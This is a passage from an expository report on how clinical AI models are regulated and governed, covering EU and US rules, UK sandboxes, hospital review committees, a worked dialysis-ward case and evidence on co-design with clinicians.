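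According to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices, and the notified body will check compliance with both the AI Act and medical device law in a single assessment. A company will need only one certificate but will have to meet both sets of requirements.

The dates changed in summer 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new schedule:

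| Type of system | Date on which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as software that prices health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For medical devices, the delay is one year. The European Parliament and Council explain that the standards and the national systems for checking compliance were behind schedule, which made the law more burdensome than expected. This is a fair reason to wait, because a company can't show that its data are "sufficiently representative" until someone has specified how to measure representativeness.

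Devices already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to meet them only if their design changes significantly. This lets hospitals keep tools they rely on, but it may also encourage companies to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving the model.

The 2028 date may not matter much for medical devices, because lawmakers are still arguing about whether Article 10 should apply to them directly. Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into device law so that companies would have one set of rules. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both laws in force. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that the Council won. As a compromise, the Commission can waive particular AI Act requirements where device law protects patients equally well.

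The industry then turned to a separate reform of device law, which the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to reduce regulatory burdens (European Parliament, 2025). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that this proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's version. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, so an engineer who starts a dataset today does not know which law will govern it when the product is ready.

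### Ten principles and the experts they call for

Regulators in other countries have relied more on principles. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of "good machine learning practice" for medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025.

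The first principle is that companies should use expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life. According to the 2021 text, a device is more likely to be safe and meet a real clinical need if its makers understand how it will fit into clinical work. The 2025 version added that they should understand its intended use. This addition is useful because a team can't sensibly choose among the three definitions of sepsis until it knows what the alert is for.

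The principle supports consultation and collaboration, but neither version specifies which disciplines a company needs or gives anyone the right to make decisions. A company that showed a finished dataset to one doctor could say it had used clinical expertise.

Several other principles concern data more directly. Test patients should represent the people the device is meant for, and training and test data should be independent of each other. A steering dashboard that shows clinicians the test score after every edit is hard to reconcile with that independence. Under the 2025 version, the reference standard should also be fit for purpose. Under both versions, companies should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

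All ten principles are advisory. An assessor can use them to ask a company difficult questions, but the company does not break the law by ignoring one.

### US guidance and the disclosure rule

The US has no equivalent of Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The FDA reviews AI devices under general device law, and most reach the market after their makers show they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Makers need evidence that the finished device performs well enough, but the law does not list what they must disclose about the training data.

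The FDA explains what it would like to see in guidance, which it labels as non-binding. Its most detailed requests about data appeared in a draft in January 2025. It asked makers to describe:

- where and when they collected the data, and which patients they left out
- how they cleaned the data and kept the test patients separate
- who labelled the data, what qualifications those people had and how they settled disagreements
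- how closely the patients resemble the Americans for whom the device is intended, and how well it performs for different groups

The request about labels would reveal some hidden decisions. If a maker reported that a line of code settled every dispute between two radiologists, a reviewer could ask why no third radiologist had looked at the images. Companies may satisfy the law another way, but reviewers can ask for more information before they decide, so a company that ignores the guidance risks a delay. That risk may do more to persuade companies to comply than the recommendation itself.

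#### Updates approved in advance

Retraining a model can turn it into a different device, which may require a new application. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the company expects to make.
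2. A protocol for collecting new data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells the deterioration model and wants to retrain it every year on records from new hospitals. Its plan might require clinicians to label the new cases by the original rules, and the retrained model to catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients in every age group. If the model passes, the company can release it without another application. If it catches only 74% of deteriorating patients over age 80, the old version stays in use. Extending the model to children would be outside the plan and need a new review.

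Under the plan, engineers and clinicians must agree on the pass mark before they see the results, when nobody has a failed model to defend. But the company would need new test patients each year, for the same reason that users of the steering dashboards do.

An approved plan is much stricter than the guidance that describes it. The company must follow the protocol and get the FDA's permission for significant changes the plan does not cover.

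#### Disclosure by record vendors

Many of the prediction tools in US hospitals never go through FDA review. The US health department office that certifies electronic record software regulated some of them through a rule called HTI-1, which it published in January 2024. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to let users see 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These included which patients the training data covered, whether race or other personal characteristics were inputs, how the developer had checked fairness, and how well the tool had performed in outside tests.

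The rule set no minimum standard for any of these. It could still have helped a hospital considering the first Epic sepsis model, because an alert doctor who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs would have had a reason to ask about timing.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a package intended to reduce the burden on software developers. The requirements had applied to vendors for less than a year, which left little time to learn whether hospitals read the disclosures or chose better tools because of them. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts. A large university hospital may get it, but a small rural one has far less power over a vendor than the federal government does.

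### Supervised trials in the UK

The MHRA uses its AI Airlock to find out where existing rules do not suit AI products. The Airlock is a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision while regulators, clinicians and engineers work out what evidence the rules should require. The pilot ran from late 2024 into 2025 and took five products, including one that drafted the summary of a radiology report, one that predicted risks for people with chronic lung disease, and one that monitored AI tools already in use at hospitals.

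The pilot mainly produced lessons about evidence, such as how to test a language model for invented statements, how much explanation clinicians need and how to notice when a tool's performance changes. These lessons concern finished products more than training data, though the last one affects when to retrain. Taking part did not give a company approval to sell its product. The pilot had five volunteers and no comparison group, so it could not establish whether a sandbox leads to better evidence or safer care. The MHRA began a second round in 2025.

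EU countries will have to run similar trials. Each must have at least one AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, according to FPF. Medical companies will then have a year to use one before their duties begin.

For broader advice, the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye doctor who helped lead the STANDING Together project on dataset descriptions. The commission brings together clinicians, patient representatives, regulators and technology companies, and it asked the public for evidence over the following winter. Its job was to recommend a new regulatory framework in 2026, which the MHRA and ministers could accept or reject. It has more influence than most advisers because it can shape a rule before anyone has drafted it.

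### Binding duties and advice

In the EU, the US and the UK, the maker of a regulated device must show that the finished product is acceptably safe and works for its stated purpose. The evidence required about the training data varies much more.

| Source of the requirement | Force |
|---|---|
| EU device law | Binding now, but with no article on training data |
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Binding on devices from 2 August 2028, unless the reform of device law changes this |
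| Good machine learning practice | Advice |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Advice, though reviewers can ask for the same information |
| An approved plan for updates | Binding on the company that holds it |
| US disclosure rule for record vendors | A condition of certification from January 2025, which the government proposed to remove that December |
| UK AI Airlock | Voluntary |

Voluntary standards such as STANDING Together can help a company meet any of these requirements, but following a standard does not prove that the company has complied with the law.

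### What engineers do about data quality

A legal duty protects patients only if it changes what someone does to the data. The best recent evidence on this is *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 people in 24 EU countries. They worked on machine-learning products in many industries, as engineers, data scientists, labellers and managers. The researchers began recruiting in November 2024 through online groups and their contacts at more than 50 organisations.

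| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **What they do** | |
| Fill in missing values | 66% |
| Match the data to the project's goals | 54% |
| Check that the data are accurate | 50% |
| **Problems they face** | |
| Missing critical values | 43% |
| Lack of documentation | 41% |
| Data privacy | 37% |
| Incorrect values | 33% |
| Bias | 30% |
| **Why they fix data problems** | |
| Effect on the model's performance | 68% |

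The researchers avoided mentioning legal obligations because people might have answered in a way that made them look law-abiding. The survey can therefore show whether engineers' work resembles what the law requires, but not whether the law is the reason for the resemblance.

The three most common activities correspond to the requirements that data be complete, relevant and accurate. But engineers would do these things anyway to get a better model, and most of them gave performance as their motive. Documentation helps outsiders more than it helps the model, and 41% said they lacked it. Without it, a company would struggle to show that it had met most of the duties in Article 10.

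Filling gaps in the data, the most common activity, could even work against the law's purpose, because some gaps reflect a doctor's judgment and filling those only makes the dataset look more complete. An engineer would need to ask a clinician which gaps those are. Wang and colleagues report on cooperation with lawyers but give no figures for cooperation with experts in the field, so their survey can't show how often engineers ask.

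Legal risk seems to influence work on fairness. People who tried to represent groups fairly were more likely to say they wanted to reduce the risk of breaking rules (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). They were also more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (0.58). Teams may do more about bias where it is worse, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and a team that never compares groups won't find bias to report, so the second correlation doesn't necessarily mean that efforts to represent groups fairly failed.

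The clearest difference was that people who worked with a legal team were familiar with an average of 3.81 aspects of handling personal data, such as managing consent, compared with 1.94 for those who didn't. They also felt responsible for more of them (2.40 against 1.26). The researchers call such collaboration "transformative", but their evidence doesn't show that it caused these differences. Large and heavily regulated employers are more likely both to have lawyers and to train their staff, so the training may be the cause.

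Healthcare did better than most industries, with an average of 4.5 aspects. But these questions were about data protection, where the main EU law had applied since 2018, while Article 10 was not yet in force. Engineers without lawyers knew little about a six-year-old law, so they are unlikely to learn the wording of a new one without help. The new law's wording also keeps changing. The guide to it in Wang and colleagues' paper cites Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which lawmakers deleted in July 2026.

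Their easiest recommendation to adopt is to give every machine-learning project a named legal contact, so that engineers can ask questions without starting a formal review. A medical project could name a clinician too. They also suggest software that blocks a release until the required documentation is written. Someone who knows the ward would still have to check that the documented assumptions are true, because the software can only confirm that the field has been filled in.

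The sample is limited because it came from the researchers' networks, 29.5% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 65 of the 250 people who started the survey do not appear in the results. People who care about data quality were probably more willing to finish the survey, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

### Protection and paperwork

One argument for binding rules is that companies and curators disclose little without them. Documenting a dataset properly is slow, so a company that does it voluntarily is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. A rule that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage, and it gives an engineer who wants more time to check the data a requirement to cite to a manager.

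Outside checks can also catch problems that a company doesn't want to find. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned after the December vote in Parliament's health committee that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but that financial interest doesn't make the warning wrong.

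Manufacturers reply that much of the extra work repeats what they already do. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. Device law already requires its maker to show that it is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no "meaningful patient safety check". *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives independent support to the general complaint. It reports that an evaluation of EU device law found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. These problems also harm patients if a useful device reaches them late or a small company gives up on it.

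The argument about duplication is persuasive for risk management and monitoring, which both laws cover, but much weaker for training data. A device can pass a clinical study on its average results while failing a group that made up 2% of the participants, and device law does not explicitly require the maker to look for that group in the training data. Team-NB says that the notified body will check compliance with both laws together, so the separate assessment that the industry fears may only add questions to an existing one. Lawmakers could move the duties in Article 10 into device law without losing anything, as long as they moved all of them.

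Neither side has shown how the rules affect patients' care. Under the EU's timetable, researchers could compare devices certified shortly before and after August 2028 to see whether the later ones perform more evenly across groups of patients or only have more documentation. They would need the training records and test results for both sets, which companies rarely publish, so regulators would have to request them before that date.

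## How hospital committees decide on data, models and retraining

A regulator can let a company sell a model, but each hospital still has to decide whether to use it. Many tools never go to a regulator, so the hospital may be the only organisation that checks them. Several large US hospitals have given this job to committees of clinicians, data scientists and managers. A committee can't change the data a vendor used for training, but it can test the model on local patients, refuse it, ask for retraining or switch it off.

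### From proposal to approval

Two of the best-documented programmes are at Stanford Health Care in California and Duke Health in North Carolina. The details differ, but a proposal goes through roughly these steps:

1. Someone proposes a model and explains what staff would do with its output.
2. Data scientists compare the training data with local patients and run the model on old local records.
3. The model scores current patients in a silent trial, in which staff don't see the scores.
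4. The committee approves the model, refuses it or asks for changes.
5. Named people monitor the model once staff are using it.
6. If it gets worse, the committee has it retrained or withdrawn.

Stanford requires a FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment of every AI system it might deploy. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. In the first, reviewers work out what problem the model would solve, how many patients would benefit, what it would cost and whom it might harm. In the second, they plan the technical work and name the people who will be responsible for the model. The third covers trials and monitoring. Clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists each lead the parts they know best.

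Bryan Health, a smaller health system in Nebraska, screens proposals more quickly. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a central group first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups (clinical, technology and security, legal, quality, and data analytics) each answer their own 12 questions, and the central group combines the answers into one account of the risks.

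As part of evaluating a model, UW Health in Wisconsin tests it on the hospital's own live data and has clinicians review it against labels that suit its intended use, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. The clinicians could catch a sepsis model tested against the wrong definition of sepsis. But the committee does not necessarily oversee a model inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is well known. This saves work, though the performance may be known only from other hospitals' patients. Researchers at Duke argue that each hospital should repeat local tests before and after deployment instead of relying on external validation, which uses patients from elsewhere (Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Publications*).

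A silent trial shows whether live data resemble the old records and whether the model's scores stay stable. It can't show whether a nurse will act on an alert, so Stanford follows it with a "loud" trial, sometimes randomized, in which staff respond to the model.

Duke's committee was overseeing 52 models in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. A data scientist and a doctor who runs the hospital's information systems co-chair it. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists nursing leaders among the members. A similar committee at UC Davis Health in California had approved 14 of the 20 models it had evaluated since March 2021, some on condition that a pilot succeeded (UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*).

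Patients have a formal part in Stanford's process. For each tool, an ethics team interviews eight to ten people, including developers, staff and patients, and aims to finish within 30 days. A standing panel of patients, trained in the basics of AI, discusses questions such as whether false alarms or missed cases are worse, and reviews the draft report. The panel advises, and a committee of senior leaders decides, according to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. Stanford's chief medical information officer said in January 2026 that those leaders attend in person instead of sending deputies (Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026)).

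### Six proposals at Stanford

Callahan and colleagues published the results of their first six assessments, which give a rare view of what such a committee approves.

| Proposed use | Patients per year | Expected to pay for itself? | Went ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve records and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
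| Detect sepsis that patients develop in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
| Find narrowed arteries, mostly in the legs | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Find a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |

Both projects that went ahead could pay for themselves, and none of the projects that needed outside money went ahead. Callahan and colleagues say that a project doesn't have to be self-funding, and six cases are too few to show that they are wrong. Still, work on the heart attack model stopped because it would help few patients for its cost, and the same reasoning would count against most models for rare diseases.

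The reviewers also found problems with the data. The cancer model was trained on data from emergency department patients, so it might have directed nurses towards people who seek care readily and away from those who don't. The committee rejected it because of the cost of hiring those nurses, so it's unclear whether the bias alone would have stopped it. The artery model was partly meant to reduce missed cases among women and patients who aren't white, and it went ahead even though the reviewers expected most of the patients it covered to be white. Callahan and colleagues explain that the committee tends to accept ethical concerns if staff can monitor them or fix them by changing the workflow.

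All this takes time. In 2024 the team could complete one stage of one assessment per month, or about four full assessments a year, and it worked on two at once. Little's law, a formula for queues, gives the time each one takes:

items in progress = items finished per month × months per item.

If each stage has two reviews in progress and finishes one per month, a review spends about two months in each stage. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a hospital's work costs over $200,000, so a few months of review is worthwhile if it prevents one bad purchase.

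### Monitoring and withdrawal

Stanford's monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides the measurements into three kinds: whether the system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. A model can run properly and be accurate without benefiting anyone, for instance if it correctly identifies patients whom nobody has time to see.

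At Duke, every tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff who report a safety problem can mark it as involving AI. A clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the governance team then join the usual investigation, and the two owners must carry out the remedy. Joyce and colleagues also advise that, if possible, different people should deploy and oversee a tool, since few people are eager to report that their own project has failed.

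Safety reports may not record that AI was involved, because patients usually can't see that it was used in their care and staff may not know either. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* adds that reports of single incidents are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in a model's performance. Hospitals therefore also need to measure performance regularly.

Withdrawing a tool also needs planning. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a team decide before launch how it would pause the tool and what staff would do without it. Otherwise a ward that depends on the alerts may keep a bad model because it has nothing to replace it with. Reverting to an older model, like undoing edits to training data, is possible only if someone has saved the earlier version.

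### Vote, veto or score

Committees can settle disagreements in several ways, and most will need more than one.

| Rule | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named person decides | Urgent or routine tasks, such as pausing a model | Depends on one person's judgment |
| Majority vote | Choosing between acceptable options | Can overrule the only members who know the ward |
| Consensus | Definitions and labels that everyone must apply | Slow, and quiet members may give in |
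| Veto | Limits that no benefit should outweigh | Can block useful work for poor reasons |
| Weighted score | Ranking many proposals | A high total can hide a dangerous failure |

The Duke and Stanford programmes rely heavily on named owners, and Stanford's committee of leaders makes the final choice. Callahan and colleagues don't describe a formal vote. This arrangement can work when the leaders agree, but a nurse who objects can't tell how much her objection will count.

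Weighted scores appeal to committees because they look objective. For example, a committee might score two models out of 10 and approve any model with a total of at least 7.

| Criterion | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 25% | 9 | 7 |
| Staff time saved | 20% | 9 | 7 |
| Low cost | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| Ease of installation | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| Safety for every patient group | 20% | 2 | 8 |
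| Weighted total | | 7.4 | 7.05 |

Model A wins, although it scored 2 for safety because it misses half the deteriorating patients in one group. Even with a safety score of zero, its total would have been exactly 7.0, enough for approval. Giving safety more weight would help in this case, but a model with better scores on other criteria could still be approved. A veto solves the problem directly. The committee would refuse any model that scores below 5 for safety, including Model A, whatever its total.

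The committee should set this limit in advance, as with the pass marks for planned updates. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, recommends "explicit go/no-go thresholds" in *AI Governance*. Anyone who vetoes a proposal should also have to give written reasons, so that the proposer knows what to fix.

### A model that misses dialysis patients

An invented case shows how these rules can work together. A hospital has used its deterioration model for two years and recently opened a ward for patients on dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood when the kidneys have failed. Over three months, the model flagged 320 of the 400 patients who deteriorated on the older wards (80%), but only 33 of 60 on the dialysis ward (55%). With 60 cases, the true rate on the dialysis ward could plausibly be between 42% and 67%. That whole range is below 80%, so chance is unlikely to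 explain the gap.

The hospital's monitoring missed the problem on the dialysis ward because the model caught 353 of 460 patients across all wards, or 77%, and the alarm was set to go off below 75%. The committee found out after a dialysis nurse reported two patients the model had missed and a data scientist then looked at her ward separately.

The nurse can explain part of the problem. Dialysis removes creatinine, a waste product the model uses to estimate how well the kidneys work. Creatinine falls after every session, and the model treats the fall as a recovery.

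A kidney doctor notices that some of the labels are wrong as well. The hospital labels an unplanned move to intensive care as deterioration, but staff on this ward often treat a collapse without moving the patient. She and the nurse check the 60 labelled cases and the ward's emergency calls. Six of the cases were planned moves, and the model had flagged none of them. Ten emergencies had no label, and the model had flagged three of them. After the team fixes these 16 labels, the model has flagged 36 of 64 cases, or 56%. The result barely changes, but the team now has the right patients to learn from.

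The data scientist then estimates what each option would have done over the same three months.

| Option | Deteriorating dialysis patients flagged (of 64) | All dialysis patients flagged | Effect on older wards | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels only | 36 | 120 | None | Two weeks |
| Lower the alert threshold on the dialysis ward | 51 | 290 | None | Two days |
| Retrain the model for the whole hospital | 50 | 160 | 14 fewer deteriorating patients flagged | Four months |
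| Withdraw the model from the dialysis ward | 0 | 0 | None | Immediate |

She retrained the model with the corrected labels, the time of each patient's last dialysis session and older records of dialysis patients from other wards. The new model catches 14 more patients on the dialysis ward and 14 fewer elsewhere, so the hospital's total stays the same. An engineer who looked only at that total would see no reason to retrain.

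Lowering the threshold catches 15 more patients but produces 155 more false alarms, or just under two a day. Only the ward's nurses can judge whether they have time to answer them. The nurses also know how staff treat patients with low scores, which the table doesn't show. If staff check those patients less often, the model may be doing harm, and withdrawing it is the safest choice. If staff check everyone equally, withdrawing the model would only take away 36 warnings.

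The committee's rules leave some of this decision to particular people:

- The hospital's quality officer must veto any model that catches fewer than 70% of deteriorating patients on a ward with at least 50 cases. The committee therefore can't leave the model as it is or only correct the labels.
- The ward's lead nurse decides whether her staff can handle more alerts. She says that they check everyone equally and agrees to a lower threshold for four months.
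- The compliance officer checks whether the vendor's contract and the regulator's rules on updates allow a separate threshold and retraining.
- The whole committee votes on whether to pay for retraining, and approves it by six votes to three.

The committee decides to use the retrained model only on the dialysis ward, so that the older wards don't lose 14 warnings. The hospital will have two models to maintain. The new one first runs silently on new patients, because the team has already used the 64 cases to compare its options. The clinical owner can switch it on if it catches at least 75% of the cases among them, and otherwise has to withdraw it from the ward.

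Another hospital could reasonably choose differently. For example, if its dialysis nurses were already ignoring alerts, it would do better to withdraw the model until the new version was ready than to send them 170 more.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on AI. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the guidance's seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, ongoing quality checks, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

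More detailed advice followed on 27 May 2026, when CHAI released "playbooks" it had developed with more than 150 people who lead work on health AI, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). In its summary, CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, advises centres to appoint someone to lead AI governance, form a committee from several departments, set up a formal intake process and define how staff can escalate or override a decision. The playbooks also cover decision rights. Together, these are most of what a shared decision-making framework needs, and a small clinic can start with them before it has any data scientists.

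The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. Its standards include governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a large network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first health network to earn the certificate.

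The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certificate applies to the organisation, not its models. A certified hospital could have a good committee and still use a model that misses its dialysis patients. Certifying the model would not have prevented that either, because the dialysis ward opened after the hospital had approved the model. The more serious limitation is that certification is voluntary, and hospitals that already have good committees need to do the least work to get it.

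### European hospitals that build their own tools

Under EU device law, a hospital can build an AI tool for its own patients without the usual assessment before use. The hospital must meet safety and quality standards and show that no equivalent product meets its patients' needs, and it can't produce the tool on an industrial scale. With less outside checking, more depends on how the hospital makes its own decisions.

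Schönfelder and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, propose a framework for this called EURAID (European Responsible AI Development). It has six steps:

1. Bring together the people whom the tool will affect.
2. Agree on its goals and exact purpose.
3. Build it.
4. Test it, including in a silent trial.
5. Train the staff.
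6. Deploy it, monitor it and eventually retire it.

One person, the "AI-System Owner", leads the project and is responsible for the tool's performance. Clinical experts define its medical purpose, data scientists look for gaps and bias in the data, and quality managers monitor patient safety. Employee representatives, whose role the US programmes do not emphasise, look after workload and job security. German law gives them a say when an employer introduces systems that monitor staff.

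Schönfelder and colleagues argue that not everyone should have an equal say in every decision. They warn that pretending otherwise would slow the work and lead to disappointment, so each group should know from the start how far its involvement goes. This is good advice, but the framework relies on building agreement at each stage, and a hospital that adopts it would still need a rule for what to do when the groups cannot agree.

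The researchers developed the framework through four workshops, with 25, 24, 17 and 5 participants, and four months of revisions. Patients contributed little. Two patient organisations gave feedback, but the researchers otherwise treated the experts as potential patients, which is a poor substitute for asking people who are ill.

The paper's three examples come from a German research project: a tool that drafts discharge letters, a voice assistant for patients in bed, and a model that predicts falls, pressure sores and malnutrition. All three involved managers, developers, clinical experts and users, but the paper lists no employee representatives, data scientists or quality managers for any of them, and no system owner for the voice assistant. The project stopped before clinical testing. The examples show that hospitals can build such tools with their staff, but they do not test the full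 framework.

### Which hospitals test their models

Most hospitals have far fewer resources than Duke or Stanford. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The hospitals reported their own testing, and a "test" could mean anything from a full silent trial to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard.

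Use of predictive AI has grown since then, reaching 71% of hospitals by 2024. The figure was 86% for hospitals in health systems and 37% for independent hospitals. Poorer hospitals are therefore less likely to have the tools and, when they do, less likely to check them. More hospitals may test their models now, but IHI says most health systems still lack the staff or money to monitor them comprehensively.

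Smaller hospitals can give several roles to one person. Schönfelder and colleagues note that this may speed up decisions but leave gaps in expertise. It also weakens the separation between the people who run a model and those who check it. At rural hospitals, patients may be missing from both the training data and the committees that write the rules. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) calls this "rural invisibility" and explains how hospitals can look for it when they assess bias or buy a product.

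A small hospital may have too few patients for a useful test, even if it has the money to run one. If ten patients deteriorate in a year and the model flags six, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the committee could not tell whether the model was excellent or dangerous.

Hospitals can get around this by pooling their results. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcomes from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each hospital. Joyce and colleagues suggest that other fields could build similar registries, and that policymakers could protect hospitals from some legal liability when they share reports of AI failures. Ten small hospitals with ten cases each would have 100 in total, enough to notice a serious fault if they all labelled deterioration the same way.

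## Whether working together improves models and patient care

Committees, labelling sessions and design workshops take clinicians away from patients. Hospitals accept this because they expect joint decisions to bring improvements, which could be in the data, the model's accuracy, clinicians' use of the tool or patients' health.

Better data doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, and a more accurate model doesn't guarantee better patient care. At Shriners Children's, standard codes made records easier to combine but did not make a model more accurate. An accurate alert doesn't help patients if staff ignore it. Even if nurses act on every alert, they may not change what happens to a patient whose doctor was about to start treatment anyway.

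| Outcome | How to measure it | Evidence that collaboration improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Check a sample of records and labels against full charts | Many accounts of errors that clinicians caught, but hardly any comparisons |
| Model accuracy | Test the model at hospitals that supplied no training data | Steering experiments, in which clinicians edited the data on their own |
| Use by clinicians | Count how often they see the output and act on it | Changes in use after developers responded to clinicians' feedback |
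| Patient health | Compare deaths, complications or recovery | Studies of finished tools against no tool |

### Where clinicians had influence in 37 projects

Most of what is known about joint projects comes from the teams' own reports. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies published since 2012 in which clinical staff helped to develop, pilot or evaluate AI that advises on patient care. The reviewers screened 4,318 records, read 64 papers in full and kept 37. In participatory design, future users help make decisions as well as test the result. Few papers used the term, so the reviewers also accepted projects that had only consulted clinicians. Only eight of the 37 called their work co-design, co-creation or participatory design.

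In six projects, clinicians helped identify variables for training. In others, they labelled data or helped design the charts and explanations that accompany a prediction. They also often pointed out problems with the data, such as unreliable routine records, inconsistent coding and too little variety among patients. Developers mostly chose the type of model and its algorithm themselves. Few project teams discussed fairness with participants, and participants in only four projects directly raised concerns such as uneven performance between groups of patients.

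Rambach and colleagues see an unequal distribution of power in this pattern. Leaving the choice of algorithm to engineers seems reasonable, since a ward nurse has no special reason to prefer decision trees to logistic regression. It matters more that clinicians often had no say in the goal. Most projects reported involving them during design or evaluation, when someone had already decided what the system was for. A doctor who joined the cost-prediction project at that stage could have improved its charts without questioning whether it should predict cost.

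Doctors took part in about three-quarters of the projects and nurses in fewer than half. Rambach and colleagues point out that this imbalance can affect the data as well as the screen design. Hospital software often has no structured field for what nurses notice, such as how well a patient is coping, so a team without a nurse may not realise that these observations are missing. One project held separate sessions for doctors and nurses so that rank would not influence what people said, but few others reported doing this.

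The papers rarely explain how much say participants had or how projects dealt with differences in power. Rambach and colleagues recorded missing details as "not reported" instead of assuming that nothing had happened. This is fair to the projects, but readers cannot tell whether participants helped make decisions or only discussed them.

This review cannot show whether participation works, because all 37 projects involved clinicians, leaving no comparison with engineers working alone. Teams that fell out or gave up are also less likely to have published. The reviewers did not rate the studies' quality. Many studies tested prototypes on small groups, and none gave systematic evidence from routine care. In four studies, several authors had ties to the company behind the system. The review is much better evidence of what clinicians contribute when asked. For example, several projects changed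 a system's logic after clinicians showed that it did not match their reasoning.

A good accuracy score doesn't show whether working together improved a model either. Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025), in *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, trained models on 953 patients in Southampton to predict which treatment a team of cancer specialists would choose. On 978 patients in Oxford, the main models had AUCs of about 0.89. Seventeen people, including clinicians, programmers and patient representatives, helped to design the tool, and the paper's title calls it "co-designed, externally validated". But they worked on the interface, which cannot change the AUC. Clinical knowledge did influence the choice of variables. For example, the researchers left out smoking and body mass index because the specialists seldom discuss them. But they did not build a second model without that knowledge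 for comparison, so its contribution is unknown.

### Co-designed care outside AI

Health services have a longer history of designing care with patients and staff, and a few researchers have measured whether patients ended up healthier. *Co-designing care for multimorbidity* (Sumner, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programmes for people with two or more chronic conditions. Of 14,376 reports, 13 met the review's criteria, and only two of those gave results for health and well-being: a randomised trial of 134 people and a cohort study of 1,933. Together, the two studies measured 17 outcomes, four of which favoured the co-designed programme.

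Even a count of four may be too high. One came from the trial, which found a benefit on a measure of negative well-being but none on its other seven measures. The other three came from the cohort study, where only frail patients did better with the programme. They kept more of their ability to manage daily activities, used less healthcare and had fewer "adverse outcomes". That last measure combined death with the other two, so the three results overlap. Sumner and colleagues also rated the cohort study as having a high risk of confounding, which means the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the programme.

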